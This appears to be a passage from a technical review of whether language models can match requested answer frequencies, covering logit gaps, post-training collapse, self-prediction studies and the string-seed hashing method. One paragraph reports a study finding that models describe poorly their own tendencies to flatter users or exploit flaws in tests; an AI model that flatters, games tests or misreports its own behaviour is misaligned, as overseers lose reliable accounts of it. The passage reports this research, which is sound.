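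The small model could not reliably do either of the other two steps. When Arabi and colleagues asked it to list five outcomes with their probabilities, most of the lists were unusable. With one prompt, 46 of 100 lists gave every outcome a probability of zero. The usable lists had a median TV of 0.71 from the target. The model's own draws were about as bad, with a median excess TV of 0.59. Replacing them with draws from ten pooled lists per target lowered the median excess TV only to 0.52.

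These results seem to contradict those of Jang and colleagues, whose models described their targets almost perfectly. The most likely reason is that Jang's prompts supplied the probabilities, while many of Arabi's required the model to compute them. The models also differ greatly in size. Arabi and colleagues limit their conclusion about written probabilities to the 1.5B model and note that earlier work found written distributions helped larger models more. Their comparison is also imperfectly matched, because the lists covered mostly less familiar distributions than the naming test, such as the highest of several dice, and a list of five outcomes cannot fully describe a distribution with twenty.

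Even this model can miss the right rates when it doesn't have to compute them. The prompt for the coin that should land heads once in 200 tosses stated both probabilities, but the model assigned heads a token probability of 67.8%.

Larger models can also state the right probabilities without acting at those rates. The models that named the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors still mostly played rock. A correct formula or percentage in a model's reasoning is therefore weak evidence about what the model will do over many calls.

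### Odds implied by a story

Lovering and colleagues tested whether token probabilities follow odds that a text implies but never states. In one of their stories, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles and takes one out. The next word, the marble's colour, should be "red" with probability 99/197, or 50.2%. GPT-4o gave it 99.7%, although the prompt for the chat models asked them to match their probabilities to the numbers.

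They varied the numbers, the colours and their order to produce 165,000 marble problems, and tested 12 models from 2024 or earlier. For two options, their distance measure is about 1.41 times the total variation distance (TV) when the model puts all its probability on those options, as GPT-4o did. Dividing by 1.41 gives GPT-4o an average TV of 0.28. Always choosing the more numerous colour would give 0.33, and always giving that colour a probability of 70% would give 0.11.

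Even a baseline that ignored the marbles did better than every model. It assigned each colour a random score and turned the scores into probabilities, for an average TV of 0.19. This method can't give any colour more than 73%, so it avoids the extreme probabilities that caused the models' largest errors. The models had the numbers, and most of them often favoured the larger one, but their overconfidence increased their error more than this information reduced it.

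The order of the colours could determine whether a model used the numbers at all. When purple came before white, GPT-4o mini put most of its probability on purple for all 100 pairs of numbers that Lovering and colleagues tried, but it tended to favour the more numerous colour when white came first.

Lovering and colleagues argue that always giving the same answer can do harm across many users, though they accept that a single answer does none. A story needs only one plausible ending, and "red" may be as good as any. But if a city has hundreds of equally good restaurants and a model always recommends the same one, each visitor gets a reasonable suggestion while the other restaurants are never recommended.

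### Can a model predict its own frequencies?

A model that cannot follow a requested distribution might still be able to predict what it will do instead. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can summarise the range of answers they would give to a question. For example, a model asked for the main city of France might answer Paris in most calls and Marseille or Toulouse in a few. A good summary would mention all three and identify Paris as the most likely answer.

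To score a summary, they sample a new answer from the model, hide one of its words, and have a second model guess the word. The second model guesses once with the summary and once with 50 of the first model's actual answers. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, the second model should assign the same probabilities both times.

Even reasoning models had trouble writing such summaries directly. They did well when they were first given a sample of their own answers to summarise, though an outside observer could do the same with that sample. This suggests that the difficulty lies in working out what their answers would be, rather than in summarising them.

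Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report better results on ethical dilemmas with two possible actions. They estimated how likely a model was to choose each action by averaging its probabilities over ten runs with written reasoning. They then asked the model to predict its eventual choice without reasoning first. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers to the same dilemmas were. Across the four tasks in the paper, models also tended to predict their own behaviour better than other models predicted it.

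A model's advantage over other models in predicting itself is the stronger evidence of self-knowledge, because general knowledge about AI systems should not give it that advantage. The result for GPT-5.2 may have a more ordinary explanation. The distance measure that Naphade and colleagues use penalises confident misses heavily, so a question that only made the model's answers less extreme could also improve the score. The predictions were also choices between two actions, so the test doesn't show that a model could accurately state "I will choose A in 30% of calls".

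*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It compares what models say about their tendencies, such as flattering users or exploiting flaws in a test, with their measured behaviour. The models' self-reports scored 0.04 on average, where higher is better, while generic reports scored 0.16. Showing the models the test items raised their score to 0.24, but generic predictions from the same items scored 0.28. With a record of a model's past behaviour, an outside analyst scored 0.28 and the model itself scored 0.19.

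The two findings may be compatible, since predicting a choice in a dilemma given in the prompt is a narrower task than describing one's general habits. Neither shows that current models can accurately state how often they give each answer. For now, the reliable way to learn these frequencies is to call the model many times and count its answers.

Knowing its own answer frequencies would not be enough for a model to correct them. One of the ten prompts that Jang and colleagues tried gave GPT-4o the exact frequency of each of its answers over 200 runs and asked it to produce the target distribution instead. The mean total variation distance (TV) fell only from 0.52 to 0.47. Every call receives the same report, so a model that responds by switching to an answer it had given too rarely will tend to do so in every call.

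The ten copies with the crashed server would face the same difficulty. Acting and holding back are equally good for a copy when the other nine each act 10% of the time, and acting is better when they act less often. So if the copies correctly predicted a rate of 5%, each would have a good reason to act, and all ten would restart the server.

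## Why do the frequencies miss the request?

Most of the error lies in the model's probabilities, not in the sampler that draws from them. Ansari's calculations showed this for favourite numbers, and *UnpredictaBench* (2026) found the same for other distributions. Its samples from Llama 3.2 1B closely matched the probabilities computed from the model's logits, even where the instruction-tuned version had collapsed towards low values.

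### How large is the error in the logits?

The formula for token probabilities gives a simple rule for two options:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = (z_A − z_B) / T

At temperature 1, a 70/30 split therefore needs a logit gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Jang and colleagues measured the gap between GPT-4o's two most likely options for four of their targets. The last column gives the temperature, calculated from the rule, at which those two options would be in the right proportion.

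| Target | Gap needed | Gap measured | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 70%, B 30% | 0.85 | 14.75 | 17 |
| Three options at 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.51 | 3.75 | 7 |
| 1 and 5 at 50% each, never 2, 3 or 4 | 0 | 9.21 | none |
| Five options at 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | 0.29 | over 16 | over 55 |

With a gap of 14.75, B comes up about once in 2.5 million draws. OpenAI's interface allows temperatures up to 2, which would raise the rate to about once in 1,600.

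A temperature of 17 would not help even if it were available, because it applies to every token in the vocabulary. Suppose 100,000 irrelevant tokens each have a logit 30 below A's. At temperature 1, they almost never appear. At temperature 17, each is about 17% as likely as A. Together they are about 17,000 times as likely as A, so the model would mostly write nonsense.

Temperature also divides every gap between logits by the same number. The 50/30/20 target requires gaps of 0.51 and 0.41 between neighbouring options, so temperature can produce it only if the model's own gaps are already in that proportion. Temperature never changes the order of the options, so if the wrong option is the most likely, it stays the most likely. No finite temperature can turn unequal logits into the exact tie that a 50/50 split requires.

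A temperature that works for one target will usually fail for another. If a request for 90/10 also produced a gap of 14.75, a temperature of 17 would yield 70/30 for that request too. The step-shaped responses described earlier suggest this could well happen, since models give nearly the same answers to quite different requests.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tested whether a higher temperature could make post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B as random as their base model. West and Potts raised the temperature until the post-trained models' next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's. The post-trained models' random integers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, because much of the added spread went to tokens that were not valid answers.

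### Options are not tokens

The logit gaps above are for options that fit in a single token. Many options, such as "move left" and "move right", take several, which makes the model's task harder. Qwen3-4B, for instance, writes 17 as "1" followed by "7". To choose evenly from the whole numbers 1 to 30, it must begin with "1" with probability 11/30, because eleven of the numbers start with that digit, but with "4" with probability only 1/30. After a "1", it must give equal probabilities to stopping and to each of the ten possible second digits.

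Raising the temperature is the wrong correction because it flattens the probability distribution at each of these steps separately. Even if the sampler allowed only valid numbers, an extremely high temperature would make all nine first digits equally likely. The model would then answer 4 in 11% of calls and 17 in only 1%.

A model can also begin its answer with something other than its choice. Ansari asked Qwen3-0.6B to reply with only a random integer. With reasoning off, the most likely first token was still "Sure", at 41%. With reasoning on, the first token was almost certain to be the marker that opens the reasoning. The probability of a digit at that position was almost zero, which gives no information about the number the model will eventually choose.

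Some of the choice may be settled before the first digit appears. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, found a prompt to which Qwen3-4B answered 17, and changed the answer to 15 by increasing the activity of one artificial neuron just before the answer began. Both numbers start with "1", and the researchers removed the increase before the model processed that digit, so the increase affected the second digit through internal results stored from earlier positions. This is one selected example, but it shows that the second digit's probabilities can depend on more than the visible text.

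When a model reasons first, it may commit itself much earlier. In one example from Gu and colleagues, the summary of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning includes "I'll pick 7", and the answer is 7. The probabilities that matter are then those at the point where it picked 7, not those at the answer token. (The commitment is not always binding. In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's summary settled on 3 and the model answered 8.)

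But early commitment does not explain the bias itself. When Gu and colleagues switched off reasoning in Qwen3-8B and asked for a number from 1 to 100, the model answered 42 every time.

### Base models and their tuned versions

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version shows how much of the error post-training adds. Jang and colleagues compared three such pairs, using the same five targets as in their test of ten prompts and 200 calls for each. The table gives the average total variation distance (TV) from the targets.

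| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The tuned models were worse on average in all three pairs, though not on every target. The tuned Llama had a TV of 0.02 on the 70/30 split, compared with 0.15 for its base. The low TV may have been luck, since the same model gave one side of a fair coin in about 91% of calls.

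Differences in prompting weaken the comparison. Base models do not reliably follow bare instructions, so Jang and colleagues showed them three worked examples first, while the tuned models received an ordinary chat message. A further experiment removed this difference by using the same prompt throughout, in the base model's format. The researchers calculated how post-training had changed each of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and added different fractions of that change to the base model.

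| Share of the change added | OLMo-2 7B, base to supervised tuning | Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.248 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.379 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

The TV rises almost steadily with the size of the change in weights, even past the size of the change the developers made. This is good evidence that the new weights cause much of the error. The prompt format also matters, since the tuned Qwen2.5 has a TV of 0.459 here but 0.540 with its normal chat format. About three quarters of the difference between the two Qwen models remains when the prompt is the same.

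More training does not necessarily have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder is the same base model trained on trillions more tokens without instruction tuning. Its average TV was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

Gu and colleagues found a similar difference in the logits when they asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9 with reasoning switched off. OLMo3-7B-Think gave 69% of its probability to 3 and another 15% to 7, while its base model gave no digit more than 14%. Two copies of the tuned model would therefore pick the same digit about 51% of the time, compared with 11% for the base model and 10% for a perfect sampler. The figures for Qwen3-8B and its base model are close to these.

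The increase can be much larger. For numbers from 1 to 30, Ansari computed a TV of 0.135 for the base version of Gemma 3 4B. The tuned version put nearly all its probability on 17, giving a TV of 0.966 out of a possible 0.967. At the other extreme, the TV for SmolLM2 1.7B rose only from 0.145 to 0.260.

West and Potts also used games to test Llama 3.1 and four post-trained versions of it. Three of these versions are successive stages of Tulu, a published post-training recipe: supervised tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The fourth is Meta's Llama-Instruct. Each model played rock-paper-scissors and a hiding game against a program that could read the model's next-move probabilities and choose the best reply. The scores below are the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost. Uniform play would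 score 0 in rock-paper-scissors and about 71 in the hiding game.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hiding, 8B | Hiding, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −22 | −15 | 34 | 51 |
| Tulu, supervised tuning | −25 | −21 | −18 | 6 |
| Tulu, plus preference tuning | −35 | −34 | −50 | −30 |
| Tulu, plus reinforcement learning | −40 | −34 | −55 | −34 |
| Llama-Instruct | −37 | −50 | −13 | −38 |

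The base models did best in every column but were still clearly exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, their most likely move typically had a probability near one half instead of one third. The post-trained models were sometimes almost fully predictable, and they were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

Larger models were not consistently better. When West and Potts asked for single random integers from 0 to 10, every 70B model, including the base model, was further from an even spread than its 8B counterpart.

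### Do rewards for correct answers cause the collapse?

Yang and Zhang suggest that the step-shaped responses come from reinforcement learning on questions with verifiably correct answers, though they do not test this. There is good theoretical reason to expect such an effect, because reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward. As with accuracy, the best policy is then to give the better-rewarded answer every time, however small its advantage. If two answers earn the same reward, every split between them scores equally well, so the reward does not keep a model at a requested split such as 70/30.

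Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier probabilities. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this penalty only counteracts the pressure to collapse, which comes from the average-reward objective. If answers A and B earn rewards r_A and r_B and the penalty has weight β, the logit gap between A and B under the best policy is the old gap plus (r_A − r_B)/β. If β is 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.14 for A adds 14 to the gap, so a model that used to choose A and B equally often would almost never choose B.

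But this kind of reward is at most part of the cause. Mistral's developers describe its post-training as supervised, with no reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its TV still rose by 0.26. OLMo-2's developers released a model from each stage of its post-training, and Jang and colleagues tested each of these models on their five targets.

| OLMo-2 7B after | Average TV |
|---|---|
| Base training | 0.236 |
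| Supervised tuning | 0.321 |
| Preference tuning | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

About 85% of the increase came before the reinforcement learning. The Tulu results for Llama are similar, and the final stage lowered scores by at most about five points. Each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, so these figures cannot show what reinforcement learning would do on its own.

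A broader version of the reward explanation also covers preference tuning, which judges answers individually too. Supervised tuning is harder to explain this way because it teaches the model to match its examples, as base training does, and so could in principle teach any frequencies.

The supervised tuning examples may be too uniform. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much 16 responses to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. They studied Olmo 3, a newer family from the same developers. Supervised tuning on reasoning written by just two other models removed 62% of the base model's diversity. A second version, tuned further on examples from more sources, had lost 38% by the end of this stage. If the models that write the examples nearly always produce 7 or 42, supervised tuning could pass on that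 bias without any reward.

Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model kept 93% of the diversity, but perhaps only because it changed the model very little. Models trained this way answered 49% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the fully trained reasoning model. Also, Karouzos and colleagues measured the diversity of text, and a model can write varied text without being able to follow requested probabilities.

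### Favourite numbers and option order

Gu and colleagues suggest that models favour numbers such as 7 and 42 because they are common in the training text. This explanation fits the results for small ranges fairly well. West and Potts found that base models already chose 7 most often from 0 to 10, though much less often than after tuning. In Ansari's data, 11 of 16 base models favoured 7 when choosing from 1 to 10.

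For larger ranges, a base model's favourite number often does not predict the tuned model's. When choosing from 1 to 30, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 a probability of 18%, more than any other number. The tuned version gave 17 only 0.04% and put 99% on 15. The tendency to avoid multiples of 10 also appeared with tuning, since the base models chose them about as often as they would if every number were equally likely. The text used in post-training could contain these patterns, but nobody has shown that it does, and Huang and Liu leave the origin of the preferences open.

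The order of the options affects the choice too. Gu and colleagues asked a model to pick evenly from "left, right, up, down, fire", and it favoured "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, it favoured "left" and "right", so it seems to have favoured the middle of the list.

When Yang and Zhang asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick between two words equally often, one designated word from each pair came up 75.5% of the time when listed first and 62.6% when listed second. Lowering a word's requested share by one percentage point completely outweighed this preference. Listing order and favourite words can therefore influence the choice when the requested shares are equal, but they do not explain why a model asked to give an answer 49% of the time almost never gives it.

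Before GPT-4o received the 40/30/15/10/5 target, its two most likely options had equal logits. Adding the target put one more than 16 logits ahead of the other. For the 70/30 split, adding the target widened the logit gap from 6.50 to 14.75. In both cases the stated probabilities pushed the model towards one answer, as if the largest percentage identified the correct one. A model trained mostly to find the best answer could easily learn to use percentages this way.

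### Are base models really better at following probabilities?

Most of the evidence favouring base models comes from tasks where the target is an even spread. A model whose answers simply vary a lot can do well on these tasks without following the request. Jang and colleagues used unequal targets, which are more informative. The table compares the models' TV, given as a range over the three pairs, with that of two simple rules that need no control over frequencies.

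| Target | Even spread | Always the likeliest option | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 30% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.03–0.15 | 0.02–0.30 |
| 40%, 10%, 0%, 10%, 40% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30–0.37 | 0.35–0.73 |
| 50%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30–0.36 | 0.45–0.50 |

With two options, the base models did better than an even spread, so they probably made some use of the stated probabilities, but on the last target they did no better than an even spread. Post-training therefore amplifies a weakness that base models already have. The tuned models concentrate on one answer, while the base models often just spread their answers out.

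The difference matters for the ten copies with the crashed server, which each need to act 10% of the time. If they ignored that figure and each acted half the time, exactly one would act in only about 1% of cases.

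## Can a model make its own randomness by reasoning?

Once a model puts nearly all its probability on one option, the sampler's draw at the answer almost never changes the outcome. Earlier draws can be more useful, especially while the model is writing text unrelated to the options, because it has no preferred option to repeat there. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) applies this idea by prompting the model to write a random-looking string of characters, then use arithmetic to derive its choice from the string. The string serves as a seed, a starting value from which a fixed procedure produces a result.

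The method needs no tools or extra training. The prompt only requires the model to write the string first, use all of it, and reason in writing before answering, and it leaves the choice of arithmetic to the model. Misaki and Akiba's ordinary comparison prompt also required written reasoning, so the string should account for the difference in results.

### From a string to a choice

Suppose a model should choose A 30% of the time and B 70%. It could proceed like this:

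1. Write a string, for example "kT4w".
2. Look up the standard code number of each character (its ASCII code). These are 107 for k, 84 for T, 52 for 4 and 119 for w.
3. Add the codes, which gives 362.
4. Divide by 10 and keep the remainder, 2.
5. Choose A if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2, and B if it is anything from 3 to 9.

The remainder here is 2, so the answer is A. If all ten remainders are equally likely, A comes up exactly 30% of the time.

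To produce other probabilities, the model only has to divide the remainders differently. For a one-third chance, assigning 33 of the 100 remainders to an option misses the target by a third of a percentage point. Misaki and Akiba show that grouping remainders in this way never increases the TV. Apart from rounding, the choice is therefore at least as close to its target as the remainders are to uniform.

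Unlike a plain sum, a rolling hash depends on the order of the characters. It starts from zero and, for each character, multiplies the running number by a fixed base, adds the character's code and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Misaki and Akiba sorted 1,200 replies from DeepSeek-R1 by method and found that the model usually used a plain sum when the options had equal probabilities and often used a rolling hash when they did not.

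In one published reply, DeepSeek-R1 had to give heads with probability 30%. It wrote a string of 31 characters beginning "8sD", treated it as a base-256 number, and calculated the remainder after division by 100 one character at a time. The first three character codes are 56, 115 and 68, so the running remainder went from 56 to 51 to 24. The model correctly got a final remainder of 29 and answered heads because 29 is below 30.

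The base, 256, was a slightly unlucky choice. Because it is a multiple of 4, each multiplication erases the earlier characters' contribution to the remainder after division by 4, so the last character alone determines whether the final number is odd or even. This hardly matters with a cut at 30, because the last character can only move the chance of heads between 28% and 32%. But if the model had used the same number for a fair coin flip, with odd for tails and even for heads, 30 of its 31 characters would have had no effect.

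### Why weak randomness adds up

The strings are not very random. Misaki and Akiba show three strings that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for different tasks. All three contain the pair "!p", which would appear in fewer than 1% of truly random strings of that length. The method can still work because the remainder of a sum can be much more evenly spread than the characters that go into it.

A coin flip decided by whether the sum is odd or even shows how. Suppose each character's code is odd with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The sum of two codes is odd when exactly one of them is, which has probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. For n characters the probability is

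P(odd sum) = (1 − (−0.4)ⁿ) / 2

where −0.4 is 1 − 2 × 0.7. This gives 0.532 for three characters, 0.505 for five and 0.49995 for ten. Every additional character reduces the remaining bias to 40% of its previous size.

The calculation assumes that the characters are independent of each other. If a model always repeated one character ten times, the sum would always be even, however unpredictable that character was.

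Misaki and Akiba prove a general version. Let M be the number of possible remainders, and let dᵢ be the TV between the i-th character's remainder and an even spread. Assume that the characters are independent, that M is a prime number and that the alphabet has at least M characters. Then the remainder of the sum satisfies

TV from an even spread ≤ ½ √(M − 1) × 2d₁ × 2d₂ × ⋯ × 2dₙ

In the coin example, M is 2 and every dᵢ is 0.2. For ten characters the bound is therefore ½ × 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.00005, which equals the bias found above. The bound shrinks with every character whose dᵢ is below one half. When M is not prime, as with 10 or 100, a longer version of the theorem also accounts for the factors of M. For example, if every code were even, the sum could never leave an odd remainder when divided by 10.

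Characters written by a language model are not independent, because each token depends on the text before it. Misaki and Akiba measured this dependence in 5,000 strings from DeepSeek-R1. For odd and even codes, the total variation distance between the joint distribution of neighbouring characters and the one expected under independence was only 0.016. For remainders after division by 9, it was 0.065. Assuming independence is therefore roughly right for neighbours, and it was about as accurate for characters two or three places apart.

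A second theorem allows characters to depend on one another. It assumes instead that each of the A characters in the alphabet always keeps a probability of at least ε, whatever came before it. The probability C that two independent copies write the same string of n characters is then limited:

C ≤ [(1 − (A − 1)ε)² + (A − 1)ε²]ⁿ

The theorem also assumes that the hash function is a random pick from a family in which any two different strings receive the same remainder with probability at most 1/M. On average over that family,

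TV from an even spread ≤ ½ √(M × C)

For a single hash function, the same bound divided by η holds with probability at least 1 − η. Both theorems, as published, also include a term for the sampling noise in a finite number of calls.

The only property of the string that affects this bound is C, the chance that two copies write the same string. With ten remainders, C must be at most 1 in 25,000 to guarantee an average TV of at most 0.01. DeepSeek-R1's strings averaged about 45 characters from an alphabet of 167, and after some characters the least likely next character had only about a tenth of the probability it would have if all were equally likely. With those figures, C is at most about 1 in 11,500 and the bound is 0.015.

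That is only an estimate, because Misaki and Akiba measured the least likely characters given only the preceding character. The models also chose their own hash functions, sometimes badly, as with the base of 256. The theorems explain how the method can work, but checking whether a particular model carries it out accurately requires counting its answers.

### How accurate are the choices?

Misaki and Akiba tested five models from 2024 and 2025, running each target ten times with 100 independent calls. Their main measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions p and q with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

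JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/m(x)) + ½ Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/m(x))

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most ln 2, or 0.693. The table gives it multiplied by 1,000, so a model that always answers tails scores 117 on a target of 30% heads and 70% tails. The last column is for a harder target with nine options, one at 36% and the others at 8% each. In each cell, the first number is for the ordinary prompt and the second is for the string seed.

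| Model | 30/70, JS × 1,000 | 30/70, TV | Nine options, TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111.5 → 3.5 | 0.297 → 0.062 | 0.638 → 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 117.3 → 9.6 | 0.300 → 0.108 | 0.633 → 0.222 |
| o4-mini-high | 86.1 → 13.1 | 0.280 → 0.131 | 0.230 → 0.148 |
| QwQ-32B | 109.5 → 2.5 | 0.296 → 0.045 | 0.609 → 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 → 1.5 | 0.262 → 0.043 | 0.458 → 0.137 |
| Pseudorandom generator | 1.9 | 0.040 | 0.128 |

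The pseudorandom generator is an ordinary computer program for producing random numbers, so its errors come only from sampling noise. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 were about as accurate as the generator on both targets. GPT-4o improved greatly but still had a bias beyond sampling noise. Its average TV of 0.108 on the 30/70 target suggests its true rate of heads was about 20% or 40%.

Misaki and Akiba also tested DeepSeek-R1 with 2 to 64 options, using common English words. The string seed was more accurate than raising the temperature, putting example draws in the prompt, or keeping a running list of earlier draws. The strongest alternative was to paraphrase the prompt and shuffle the options between calls. This worked well for equal probabilities but less well for unequal ones, which makes sense because shuffling can even out a preference but cannot produce a 30/70 split. A much shorter version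 of the string-seed prompt was about as accurate as the full one.

The improvement was much smaller for numbers on a continuous scale. Misaki and Akiba tested DeepSeek-R1 on numbers between 0 and 1 and measured the largest gap between the share of draws below any point and the expected share. This gap fell from 0.22 with the ordinary prompt to 0.19 with the string seed, while a perfect sampler would average about 0.085 over 100 draws. So far, the method has worked mostly with short lists of options.

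The model also used the method to play rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs from a public collection. Each match lasted 100 games, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. The programs could see all earlier moves, while the model saw none. With the string seed, the model's average score was close to zero. It scored lower when the prompt told it to play the equilibrium without a string, and it lost consistently when the prompt only told it to vary its moves.

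Uniformly random play would also average zero, although chance typically moves the score of a single match by about eight points. The test was easier than it may appear because every call used the same prompt, with no record of earlier moves. The model's moves were therefore independent, so the programs had no pattern across moves to learn and could profit only from a move that came up too often. A model that can see the match so far might still fall into patterns, such as changing its move after a loss, and these matches cannot rule that out.

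### Long strings, short strings and failures

Misaki and Akiba asked DeepSeek-R1 for strings of different lengths on the nine-option target.

| Characters requested | TV |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.446 |
| 16 | 0.222 |
| 24 | 0.141 |
| 32 | 0.151 |
| 64 | 0.244 |
| 128 | 0.264 |

Eight-character strings were hardly better than no string, which gave 0.458 in the main test. Strings of two or four characters were worse than no string by a related measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A likely reason is that the same few very short strings come up repeatedly. An ordinary request without a string at least tends to produce the option with the largest share, but a frequently repeated string can point to any of the nine options.

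Accuracy was highest at 24 characters and then declined, which Misaki and Akiba attribute to mistakes in the longer calculations. If they are right, the mistakes must produce some remainders more often than others. Mistakes that were equally likely to produce any remainder would not reduce accuracy, because a wrong remainder would be as random as the right one.

Longer reasoning also helped. Misaki and Akiba had s1.1-32B, a model whose reasoning length they could control, produce 1,000 whole numbers from 0 to 127 using strings it generated. The numbers became more evenly spread as the reasoning grew from about 500 tokens to 30,000. Misaki and Akiba suggest that long reasoning leads to more complex strings, and that this explains the good results of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. This cannot be the whole explanation, because o4-mini-high is also a reasoning model and had the largest remaining error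 of the five models on the 30/70 target.

Small models often could not carry out the method. A string seed reduced Qwen3-4B's divergence on the 30/70 target from 117 to 42, in the same units as before, but raised it from 31 to 56 on a choice among three equally likely options. It made Qwen3-1.7B much worse at simulating a fair coin, raising the divergence from 21 to 107, about as far off as a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time. Size was not the only factor, though. With a string seed, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with stronger reasoning training went from 117 to 2.1 on the 30/70 target, about as good as the pseudorandom generator.

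Among the five larger models, only QwQ-32B's fair coin result got worse, from 2.4 to 3.4. The difference is well within the noise, but Misaki and Akiba looked for a cause and found that 947 of 1,000 strings QwQ-32B wrote for this task began with the digit 7. In 50 replies, the model used only the first character to decide. The string began with 7 in 45 of them, and those 45 replies produced 43 tails and 2 heads.

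The repeated 7 is harmful only when the choice depends on it alone, because using the rest of the string removes almost all of the bias. Suppose the first character's code is odd 95% of the time and the codes of ten further characters are each odd 70% of the time, all independently. The probability of an odd sum is again within 0.00005 of one half.

A model can also make a choice that the string doesn't determine. Misaki and Akiba warn that reasoning models may invent a calculation without using the string, and they recommend telling the model to write out its working. The arithmetic also can't prevent bias if the model tries several strings and keeps the one whose result it prefers, or changes the rule after seeing the result. In one story-writing task, DeepSeek-R1 drafted stories from several strings in its reasoning before giving its final output. For a mixed strategy, the model should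 settle on the rule before it calculates the result, and then accept that result.

### Why other reasoning methods failed

These results may seem to conflict with those of Jang and colleagues. One of their ten prompts, described earlier, gave GPT-4o a sampling algorithm to work through, and its answers still collapsed. GPT-4o had to generate a random number u between 0 and 1, then choose the option whose range contained u. For a target of 70% A and 30% B, A's range runs from 0 to 0.7.

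In 200 calls with this target, every u that GPT-4o wrote was between 0.23 and 0.65. The model applied the rule correctly each time, but because u was always below 0.7, it always answered A. On some other targets, the model also gave answers that didn't follow from u. Its answer matched u in only 37.5% of calls when it had to choose evenly among 1 to 5, and in only 20% on an uneven five-option target.

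DeepSeek-R1's coin flip ended almost the same way as Jang's algorithm, by comparing a number from 0 to 99 with 30. But DeepSeek-R1 calculated its number from 31 characters, while GPT-4o wrote down u without calculating it, so GPT-4o's bias toward certain numbers directly affected the result. GPT-4o was tested with both methods in separate studies. On the mirror-image target of 30/70, its TV was 0.108 with a string seed, whereas with Jang's algorithm it stayed at 0.30, the value for total collapse.

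Gu and colleagues found the same weakness in seeds that models choose for themselves. They gave models the code of a simple pseudorandom generator and asked them to work through it by hand. When the prompt supplied a different seed for each call, models above a certain size did this accurately. When the models had to choose the seed first, they favoured certain seeds, and their final answers were biased again.

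In one example, Qwen3-14B had to pick a random letter and, without being told to, imitated an old type of random number generator. It chose the seed 1234, squared it to get 1,522,756, took the digits 2275 from the middle, and divided by 26. The remainder was 13, so it answered "m", the thirteenth letter. The calculation is correct, but every copy of the model that starts from 1234 and follows the same steps will also answer "m". A seed such as 1234 seems an obvious choice, like 42 or 7 when a model picks a number.

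The results therefore all indicate that reasoning cannot make a predictable number random. A string seed works better because it combines many sampled characters, so a strong bias in one character need not determine the answer. A short string, or a calculation that uses only part of a long one, loses that advantage.

### Arithmetic cannot add randomness

The amount of randomness available can be measured by entropy, which in bits is

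H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If a model chooses an option by applying a fixed calculation to a string it generated, the choice cannot have more entropy than the string, because the same string always gives the same option. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, a 30/70 choice has 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) + 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7), or 0.88 bits, and a choice to act 10% of the time has 0.47 bits. A model whose strings have less than 0.88 bits of entropy therefore cannot produce a 30/70 choice from them, whatever hash function it uses.

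A 45-character string needs only about 0.02 bits per character to reach this minimum. In practice it needs much more, because the model's rule doesn't depend on which strings are common. For example, the earlier guarantee of a TV of 0.01 requires that two copies of the model write the same string at most once in 25,000 times, which corresponds to at least 14.6 bits.

The most common string sets a second limit. All the copies that write it make the same choice, so that option is at least as probable as the string. If 80% of copies wrote the same string, one option would come up at least 80% of the time, and no rule for turning strings into choices could produce a 30/70 split.

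Under ordinary sampling, string seeds can give the ten copies with the crashed server both the 10% restart rate and the independence they need. Each copy could add up the codes in its string and restart the server only if the total ends in 0, which would happen about 10% of the time if the last digits were evenly spread. The sampler draws separately for each copy, so the copies choose independently even though their strings resemble one another. The closest target Misaki and Akiba tested was a choice among three options at 10%, 20% and 70%. On it, QwQ-32B's TV fell from 0.294 to 0.035, a value within sampling noise, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.297 to 0.099.

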